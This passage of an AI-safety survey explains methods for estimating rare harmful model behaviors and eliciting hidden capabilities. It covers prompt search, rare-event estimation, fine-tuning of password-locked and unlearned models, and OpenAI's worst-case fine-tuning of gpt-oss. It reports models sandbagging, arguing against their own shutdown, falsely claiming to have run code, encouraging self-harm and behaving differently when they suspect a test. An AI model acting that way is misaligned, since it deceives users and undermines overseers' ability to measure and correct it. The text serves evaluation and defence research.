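The altered model also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, if the altered model seldom writes one kind of harmful reply that the original does write, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will be too low. When such a reply does turn up, its weight p/q is so large that it can make the estimate very inaccurate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original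 model and periodically shift the sampling budget toward unfinished replies that seem likely to end in the behavior.

A good estimate of r for one prompt may not help much in predicting r for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. On one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies was about one in a million. With the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimated rate was 19 percent. Because that rewording was the most extreme of 25, it shows the range of effects more than the typical effect.

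An optimized prompt is chosen from many candidates for producing the behavior unusually often, so most rewordings of it will probably produce the behavior less often. The auditor has to measure those rewordings separately, and also needs fresh replies to measure the rate for the found prompt itself.

### Searching while keeping track of probability

Importance sampling also works on prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use it to estimate how often a model will produce a certain token t when its inputs come from a known distribution:

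Pr[M(x) = t] = E[(p(x) / q(x)) × 1(M(x) = t)], with x sampled from q

M(x) is the token the model gives for input x, and 1(M(x) = t) is 1 if that token is t and 0 otherwise. p(x) is the probability of x under the known distribution. Inputs sampled from p would rarely produce t, so the researchers sample from another distribution, q, that favors inputs likely to produce it. Suppose 30 percent of the inputs sampled from q produce t, and each of these is a million times more likely under q than under p. The estimated probability that an input sampled from p produces t is then 0.3 × 10^−6, or three in 10 million.

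Wu and Hilton use gradients to construct q in two ways. One method treats every position in the input separately and makes a token more probable if the gradient suggests that it favors t. The other adapts GCG into a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to:

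q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(M_t(x) / T)

M_t(x) is the model's raw score for t, and the constant T controls how strongly that score matters. The walk therefore spends most of its time on inputs that are fairly probable under p and also favor the target. Ordinary GCG ignores p, so it cannot distinguish a likely input from one that nobody would send.

They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words drawn independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods had only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be much use. Both gradient-guided methods gave better estimates than random sampling. The version of GCG gave the best estimates on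 the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

This is the most direct answer to the problem of extremes, because it turns a gradient-guided search into an estimate of a rate. Wu and Hilton point out that any method for finding bad inputs can be used this way, as long as one can calculate the ratio p/q. But their setting differs greatly from ordinary chatbot use. The tokens in each input are independent, and the behavior is a single output token that is fully determined by the input. The behaviors that worry safety researchers usually unfold over long texts or many actions.

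The estimate also depends on the search succeeding. If the search finds no input that produces the target, the estimate is zero, even though the true probability may be higher. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would fail, but the probability of each output is easy to estimate because the function spreads its outputs almost evenly.

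Another method needs no successful input. It splits the model's internal activity into two parts and combines parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target. In tests, this was less accurate than the gradient-guided methods but better than random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over inputs often give a probability estimate of zero for the rarest targets. They also criticize how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The scoring formula can't handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to other targets whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating an unknown risk would not have those true probabilities.

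Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, using gradients to move through the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. If one sample in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on through six thresholds, the final event has a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. Their method often beat the best alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that combines parts of different samples could do better, because it tends to estimate too high. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer overestimating its probability to underestimating it.

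All these estimates hold only for the distribution of inputs that the researchers chose. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a similar series of thresholds to estimate how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive replies. They generate prompts by choosing random points among a separate model's token embeddings and taking the nearest tokens, which need not form sentences. The results varied substantially with the model that supplied the embeddings. They say that their probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how common the behavior is in use.

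### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer with a sample of realistic queries can try to predict whether a behavior would appear across a much larger number of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the behavior. Most of these probabilities may be tiny, but the largest in a sample grow in a fairly regular way as the sample gets bigger.

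The method uses a transformed version of each elicitation probability p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the riskiest queries, ψ should rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the sample and extend it. If p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase divides the exponent by the same number. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has been divided by 1.5, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2 percent, and the riskiest in a million about 6.5 percent.

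From this line, Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries.
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers every query once.

The total risk across many queries can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63 percent.

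To test the forecasts, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk in sets of up to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values of ψ. The new method came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. It underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while the simpler method did so 72 percent of the time. These tests mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate.

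They also tested a propensity more directly by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two actions in invented scenarios. The bad choice would, for example, increase the model's own power. The researchers varied the system prompt, which told the model to assist with sales, medicine or some other kind of work. Their forecast of the highest probability of the bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the sample has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the error was 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

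The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. An auditor therefore can't improve a forecast by adding optimized prompts to the sample, because a prompt found by search is not a random draw from what users send, and its high elicitation probability would distort the line. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, so one unusual query can shift them, and the largest sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the sample.

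Jones and colleagues see optimization as a different approach from forecasting, with its own weaknesses. It can find behaviors too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. Forecasting relies on the pattern in the sample continuing, while optimization relies on the search finding the prompts that matter, so an evaluator who uses both depends less on either assumption.

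### Lower bounds on what realistic prompts bring out

Another approach is to make the search itself produce prompts that people might write. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (June 2025). It used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a described behavior in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The prompts revealed previously unknown behaviors, including dangerous encouragement in response to ordinary-seeming messages.

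Such training stalls when the behavior is rare, because almost every prompt gets a reward of zero. Transluce's solution is the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target's replies fit the description. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method samples replies from a modified version of the target that shows the behavior more readily, then adjusts the reward to account for how likely the original model is to write the same replies.

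A standard inequality shows how this kind of adjustment gives a lower bound:

log E_p[S] ≥ E_q[log S + log p(y) − log q(y)]

S is a judge's score for reply y, and p and q are the reply's probabilities under the original and modified models. E_p and E_q are averages over replies from each model. The left side is the logarithm of the original model's average score, and estimating the right side requires only samples from the modified model.

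For example, suppose every reply from the modified model earns the full score of 1. The original model is a tenth as likely to write half of these replies and a thousandth as likely to write the rest. The bound is then 1 percent, because averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean of 1/10 and 1/1,000. The original model actually writes replies from this set about 5 percent of the time, and it may also show the behavior in ways that the modified model never does. The bound can therefore be well below the true rate. It is useful for training because it still rises when a prompt makes success slightly more likely.

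A PRBO of 1 percent means that the behavior occurs in at least 1 percent of responses, on average, to prompts written by the trained model. It does not measure how often the behavior occurs with the prompts users send. Training that model to write realistic prompts makes it more plausible that users send similar ones, but how often they do is still unknown.

### A catalog of unexpected behaviors

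Transluce later applied automated search on a much larger scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 1,300 patterns of behavior, with over 175,000 transcripts, from six models with public weights: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. Some patterns are fairly harmless, such as inventing a name for the user or answering an English question about ethics in Russian. Others include encouraging self-harm, giving illegal advice and making inappropriate advances. Many of the published prompts read like messages from real users.

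The researchers looked for behaviors that a single message could bring out. They used a white-box search that evolved prompts toward a behavior and a black-box method that generated and tested many prompts. A judge model then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply to decide whether it showed the behavior.

The search often exploited gaps in the judge's questions, especially when the behavior was hard to bring out. One early judge counted a suggestion to apply ice to the skin as harmful advice. To fix such mistakes, people labeled the transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with the labels. A judge that works well on ordinary replies can fail on replies from a search, because the search favors replies that the judge wrongly accepts.

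Chowdhury and colleagues grouped the successful prompts into patterns and sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behavior occurred. The rates ranged from about 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. This is a much better measure of r than one striking transcript, and the grouping is a step toward counting kinds of prompts. But the total of 1,300 depends on how hard the researchers searched and how finely they divided the patterns. To learn how many users a pattern affects, a developer would still have to find out how many of them write such messages.

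Longer conversations are harder to search. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) looks for natural multi-turn conversations in which a rare behavior appears. Its method revises its approach to the conversation after each round and combines the target's ordinary next-token probabilities with those the target gives when prompted to show the behavior. It improved on the standard method in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior. Combining the probabilities makes the behavior more likely than it would be in ordinary use, so a conversation found this way shows what the target might write, but not how often it would.

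### Counting prompts of the same kind

To estimate s, an auditor has to decide what counts as a prompt like the one the search found. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, avoid this problem by searching for descriptions of kinds of queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. For each description, one model writes many realistic queries that fit it, the target answers them, and another model scores how badly the answers break a rule, such as a rule against sexism. The description's score combines the scores of all these answers, so a single unusual query cannot give it a high score by itself. The method also filters out queries that explicitly ask for bad behavior.

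Across seven models and 12 rules, the search found bad categories with fewer queries than random sampling. Some results depended on unexpected combinations. For example, questions about the future of technology were much more likely to produce claims about AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

After a gradient-guided search, an auditor could use the same approach by drawing a description from the found prompt, having a language model write new queries that fit it, and measuring how often the behavior follows. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measures how changing individual features of a model's situation affects unsanctioned behavior, and takes explicit precautions against circular analysis. Here, it would be circular to choose a description because it fits certain bad replies and then count those replies as evidence for it.

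The auditor would then need real traffic to see how common the category is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses conversations with earlier models to forecast rates of misbehavior in new models before release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out some kinds of use, including conversations with attached files, but it is much closer to ordinary use than any set of invented prompts.

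Even a sample of this size gives little information about very rare behaviors. If a behavior appears in none of 1.3 million random conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A service with 2 billion conversations a day could then have up to about 4,600 cases a day.

A category can also be too rare to count directly. The medicine question in the earlier example makes up one query in 10 million, so a sample of 1.3 million would probably contain none. The auditor could instead estimate the share by multiplying the shares of its parts. If one query in 5,000 asks about combining medicines and one in 2,000 asks for a table, then one in 10 million should do both, provided the two are unrelated. If people who ask about medicines ask for tables more often than other users do, the true share is higher.

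Traffic data and prompt search are therefore most useful together. The search can find a combination of features that nobody thought to test, and the traffic data can show whether those features are common. This check usually fails for nonsense strings, because the only thing they are known to have in common is that they produce the behavior.

### Fluent prompts and realistic prompts

EPO's fluency term penalizes text to which a language model assigns low probability, so the search favors more probable prompts. Under the model used to measure perplexity, a 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 115 is about 10^22 times as probable as one with a perplexity of 1,481. A fluent prompt is also easier to reword and describe, which helps an auditor find the wider category it belongs to.

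EPO's fluency penalty resembles Wu and Hilton's formula for q, which also favors inputs that are both probable and effective. EPO searches for the prompts with the best scores, while Wu and Hilton use a random walk to sample inputs and estimate a probability. Adding a fluency penalty to a search therefore produces a more plausible extreme case, but doesn't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

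Low cross-entropy is also not the same as realism. A sentence from an encyclopedia may have very low cross-entropy, although hardly anyone would send it to a chatbot. Repeating a phrase many times makes each repetition easier to predict, so the text becomes more fluent by this measure but less like a real query. Real users make spelling mistakes, switch languages and paste in error messages, all of which can raise the cross-entropy.

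Averaging cross-entropy over a prompt can hide a few strange tokens. Suppose a 100-token prompt has 95 ordinary tokens with a cross-entropy of 3 each and five strange ones with 12 each. The average is 3.45, so the perplexity rises only from about 20 to 32. If the five strange tokens cause the behavior, we can infer almost nothing from the prompt's fluency about how often the behavior will occur.

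A prompt can be fluent and still describe an unlikely situation. A well-written email might contain the password to a bank, a statement that all monitoring has stopped and a request that the model use its own judgment. Each sentence is easy to predict from the ones before it, but few users will send anything like it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains a language model to write prompts instead of searching for them with gradients. That can give more natural text than a penalty on individual tokens, but the prompts may still describe unrealistic situations.

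### When an odd prompt looks like a test

Another possible disadvantage of strange prompts is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. People who send a chatbot long strings of mixed-up symbols are often testing it or trying to break its safeguards, and published examples of such strings may be in its training data. A model could plausibly learn to associate them with tests.

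A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias a propensity estimate in either direction. The model might behave better than usual, leading the auditor to underestimate the risk. Or it might treat the situation as unreal and take a harmful action that it would avoid if it thought real people were involved, leading the auditor to overestimate the risk.

Evaluation awareness is a problem even with more natural tests. In a 2026 report on its audits, Anthropic found signs of it in some runs. It chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not say that it was in an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests whether simulations based on real conversations make models less suspicious than handcrafted evaluations do. This matters to OpenAI because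 its forecast will be wrong if the model behaves differently during the simulation.

These findings give reason to worry that garbled prompts make models more aware of being tested, but they do not show that this happens. Researchers could test it by comparing four versions of the same request: the ordinary request, the request with the optimized string added, the request with a scrambled string that does not bring out the behavior, and a fluent rewording that does. For each version, they would record how often the model mentions a test and how often it misbehaves. If it mentioned tests more often with both strings than with either fluent version, the garbling would be the likely cause. With white-box access, they could also check for an internal signal of suspicion.

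## How does it compare with fine-tuning the model?

Prompt search leaves a model unchanged and looks for an input that brings out a behavior. An evaluator who has the weights can instead fine-tune the model, training it further to show the behavior, and then test it again. Fine-tuning has usually recovered hidden skills more reliably than prompts have, and often with much less computing. However, the evaluator is then testing a different model, which may have learned the skill during fine-tuning.

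The evaluator trains the model on some tasks and keeps others for the test. In supervised fine-tuning, the training tasks come with good answers, called demonstrations, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

Many evaluators save memory by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The added matrices are called an adapter.

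### How few demonstrations unlock a model

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models to find out how much training it takes to recover a hidden skill without the password. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the task. Eighty percent of the training prompts that called for weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby." This taught the model to respond only to the right one.

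The researchers locked models on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition math problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with longer answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a whole program and is easier to memorize.

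The training also carried over to tasks it did not include. Demonstrations of mathematics problems at one difficulty level unlocked the other levels, and training on programming helped unlock mathematics. Transfer between subjects usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked to begin with. This helps an evaluator who can write good answers only to the easier problems.

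Fine-tuning worked less well with poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below its own hidden capability, no matter how many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

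Even correct demonstrations can be unsuitable for fine-tuning. On the code-explanation task, training on reference explanations left a large performance gap, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model used to create the lock.

### When nobody can write the answers

If a model is better at a task than any available expert, the evaluator may be able to recognize good answers but not write them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested several kinds of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, called expert iteration, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the program kept the best 64 from each round and trained the model on them.

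Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model with 1 billion weights that was very bad at such problems. The locked model gave so few correct answers that training had little to reinforce. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then produced more correct answers. A prompt search that scores sampled replies has the same difficulty when correct answers are rare.

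Real hidden skills may be harder to unlock than these. The researchers first trained most of their models to do the task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to bring out, and they did not try to make the locks resist training. They also worried that a lock added to a finished model might be shallow. To check, they trained very small models that were locked from the start, using a toy task of applying simple functions in order. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations, but training still unlocked them.

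Other locks have resisted fine-tuning better. It worked on the circuit-broken models from Hofstätter and colleagues but largely failed on those from Le and colleagues.

### Using training to estimate what prompts could do

Fine-tuning could also help evaluate models whose weights will stay private. If training always recovered at least as much as the best prompt, its result would be an upper limit on what users could get by prompting. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods at different strengths.

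They tried to recover the models' knowledge of dangerous biology with five input attacks and six tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activity. The input attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, a search for fluent text, a method in which another language model revises the prompt, and a handwritten prompt. Two of the tampering attacks added optimized disturbances to the input vectors or the activity in later layers, and another removed some of the weights. The other three fine-tuned the models, one on ordinary encyclopedia text and two on biology papers.

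Each attack had to work on any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best version from four of the unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
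| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who tried only the five input attacks would have thought that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge. TAR was designed to withstand tampering and was the only method that mostly did. However, the TAR models had also lost much of their ability to write fluently, so their resistance has little practical use.

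Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much on 64 of the 65 models. They then used an input attack from AISI, known only to team members connected with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious estimate but did not predict well which models were most vulnerable to prompts. The attacks that disturbed internal vectors, removed weights or trained on ordinary text tracked the success of input attacks more closely. The researchers built a statistical model to predict the success of the worst input attack from the results of four other attacks. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

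The limit suggested by fine-tuning is an observed pattern and is not guaranteed to hold for the next prompt. All 65 models descend from the same Llama model, and most are snapshots from eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent tests. The original model is an exception, since the best input attack raised its score to 75 percent and the best tampering attack raised it only to 71 percent.

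The team repeated the study with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests or, in one case, to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to outperform input attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of one kind of attack predicted those of the other. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered many tampering attacks and defenses into one set of tests, which should make it easier to compare other models.

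The tampering attacks also used less compute than the leading input attacks. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight unlearning methods, one training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

### Training can teach

Biology papers contain facts about biology, so training on them could have taught the model some of the knowledge it seemed to recover. Sixteen steps are probably too few to explain gains of 30 or 40 points across a broad test this way, but the concern grows with more training. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training on one demonstration raised a sandbagging model's hacking score well above the score it reached when given its password.

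Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, and whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model too, so the evaluator should include what the model could learn. If users can only send text, a skill that appeared during fine-tuning might make the model look more dangerous than it is.

One way to separate eliciting from teaching is to restrict how much the training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only small, randomly chosen sets of parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. So few parameters leave little room to store a complicated new skill, which suggests the models already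 had most of what they needed.

### Counting what the training supplied, in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. A correct answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. An answer the model considers certain costs nothing, and the answer to a four-option question costs 2 bits if the model is guessing. The excess description length, or EDL, is:

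EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average loss on a new example after training. The sum measures how improbable the training answers were under the model as it learned. Subtracting n × L removes the loss that would remain even after training, so the result measures how much the model learned that carries over to new questions.

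Suppose two models train on eight multiple-choice questions with four options each, and both begin by guessing. One already has the skill and only needs to learn what the evaluator wants, while the other has to learn the subject. The table gives made-up losses in bits.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
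| Has to learn it | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After training, both models give the right answer to a new question a probability of about 87 percent, which is a loss of 0.2 bits per question. The values in the first row add up to 3.4 bits, so the EDL is 3.4 − 8 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second row adds up to 10 bits, so its EDL is 8.4 bits. The two models score the same as each other both before and after training, but the second absorbed almost five times as much information.

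The size of the training set also matters. If training had stopped after one, two, four or eight examples, and L were the loss on the next question, the model with the skill would have absorbed 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 or 0.23 bits per example. The model without it would have absorbed 0, 0.2, 0.65 or 1.05. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to tell whether training elicits a skill or teaches one, because the information per example falls steadily in the first case and may rise for a while in the second.

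If the answer key is random, the EDL is about zero. A model may memorize all eight answers, which takes 16 bits, but the answer to each new question still takes 2 bits, and 16 − 8 × 2 = 0. A high EDL therefore can't come from memorization alone.

A single example may be enough to determine how the model should handle every later question, even though a four-option answer carries at most 2 bits. This can happen if the model already has several suitable skills and the example only has to select one. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 follow-up, reports such cases in experiments. Across several model families and kinds of task, elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a similar level.

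In one experiment, the team taught a model multiplication in a different notation before the main training. The later task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the thresholds they use to distinguish the two fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what a model already knows.

EDL depends on the training method, so evaluators should use it to compare only models trained with the same method. It also counts everything the model learns, including how to format an answer. A model that has to learn both a format and a skill may learn a lot from the first few examples, less from the next ones and then more again, which can hide the pattern. Scoring only the answer itself reduces this problem. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

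Reinforcement learning allows a different check, which is to train the model with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must have another source. The model can still learn to use the information in the questions better. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation* (2026) argues that the type of training matters less than whether it makes existing behaviors more likely or adds something through search, tools or new information.

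### Training a small part of the model to find a hidden tendency

In a propensity evaluation, the score after ordinary fine-tuning is very weak evidence of how the model tended to behave before. Enough examples of flattery will make almost any model flatter its users. But a model that already flatters in some situations might learn to do it everywhere more easily than a model that never does.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. They write a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior, without the context that normally triggers it. They then train the model on them, usually for 100 steps, but let the training change only a random fraction p of the adapter's parameters. Another language model judges how strongly the behavior appears in replies to new prompts. They repeat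 this for several values of p and compute:

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all parameters)

They call R the recovered elicitability. A value near 1 means that the small fraction brought out the behavior about as strongly as full training. The useful values of p are mostly from 3 to 25 percent, because no model learns anything when p is too small and every model learns the behavior when it is too large.

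A value of R means little without a comparison, because some behaviors are easier to learn than others. The researchers therefore run the same procedure on a control model, or train the suspect model on control behaviors.

They first tried it on five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B. When the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the replies, one organism agreed with faulty reasoning, one left out warnings about danger, one left tasks unfinished, one argued against its own shutdown, and one recommended tempting quick fixes. Each had a control model that behaved well under the same system prompts.

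Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the model organisms from their controls. Five prefilled the start of the model's reply, and the other five prompted it to play a different character. But when Kane and colleagues trained 5 percent of the parameters, every organism showed its hidden behavior more strongly than its control did.

They then compared the organisms by training each one on all five behaviors. Four of the five learned their own behavior almost as well as with full training and did not learn the others. The fifth, the model that left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behavior.

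The training examples do not have to match the hidden behavior exactly. One model from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors, had learned to be skeptical of certain AI laws. The team trained it on replies that dismissed internal safety checks and called for the rapid release of powerful models. All seven AuditBench models the team tested learned from such related examples more readily than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. But the team had chosen those seven partly because they showed their planted behaviors clearly, so subtler behaviors may be harder to detect.

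### Behaviors that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tested two behaviors that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, sometimes writes as though it is distressed after several turns of conversation. Training 15 to 25 percent of the adapter was enough to make it do so about as strongly as full training did, while two control models of similar size did not reach that level.

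In a separate comparison, 5 percent was enough for Gemma to express distress, but it needed at least 25 percent to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. The fraction needed for distress differed between the two comparisons, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

The other case allows a direct comparison with prompt search. *WeirdChat* had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had no way to do so, but none that led it to lash out at users in anger or recommend hard drugs. Before training, Kane and colleagues saw no sign of the invented code runs on their ordinary test prompts. After they trained 5 percent of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for inventing code runs and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors.

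The two methods look for different things, so their agreement makes it less likely that the invented code runs are an artifact of either one. But the result covers only three behaviors in one model, and it may have another explanation. Developers train models not to abuse users or promote drugs, so these behaviors may be hard to learn whether or not the model has a hidden tendency toward them. Claiming to have run code is much closer to what a coding assistant normally writes. It would help to separate the explanations if the same examples were used to fine-tune another model that never invents code runs.

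The test also can't replace a prompt search, because it doesn't reveal the context that triggers the behavior. An auditor who learns that Qwen readily claims to have run code when it hasn't still doesn't know which users will see this, or how often. The auditor also has to suspect the behavior beforehand and write examples of it, whereas a search that maximizes an internal feature can turn up something unexpected.

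Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the test wrongly flags a model or misses a hidden behavior, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The test takes fairly little compute on small models. The 993 runs on the five Qwen3-8B organisms and their controls took 291 hours on one GPU, or about 18 minutes each. An audit of many behaviors would need a set of examples for each, along with several fractions and controls.

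### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss before releasing it

Capability evaluators have already used fine-tuning to help decide whether to release a model. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so anyone could retrain the model and OpenAI could not withdraw it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI used fine-tuning to try to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

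They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. To teach it to spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real procedures.

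The effect on biology was large. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others.

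Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, but its gain on harder exercises was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints. The gains in biology had come mostly from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped here, because the model had never refused the hacking tasks and browsing gave it useful information only 4 percent of the time. Its failures came more often from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early.

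A good prompt search would probably produce some similar results. A jailbreak can overcome refusals, and the team used jailbreaks to test competing models on the long biology questions. But training can teach a model to browse well over many steps, which GCG can't easily optimize for.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" level of capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The evaluation contributed to the decision to release the weights.

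It did not matter whether the training taught the model new skills, because an attacker could teach it the same ones. The greater concern was that the team had not trained it well enough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their software for running the model was simple. They also acknowledge that restoring the biology texts removed from the original training data might have increased the model's risk. They did not retrain the competing open models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could do with those.

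### Soft prompts between the two

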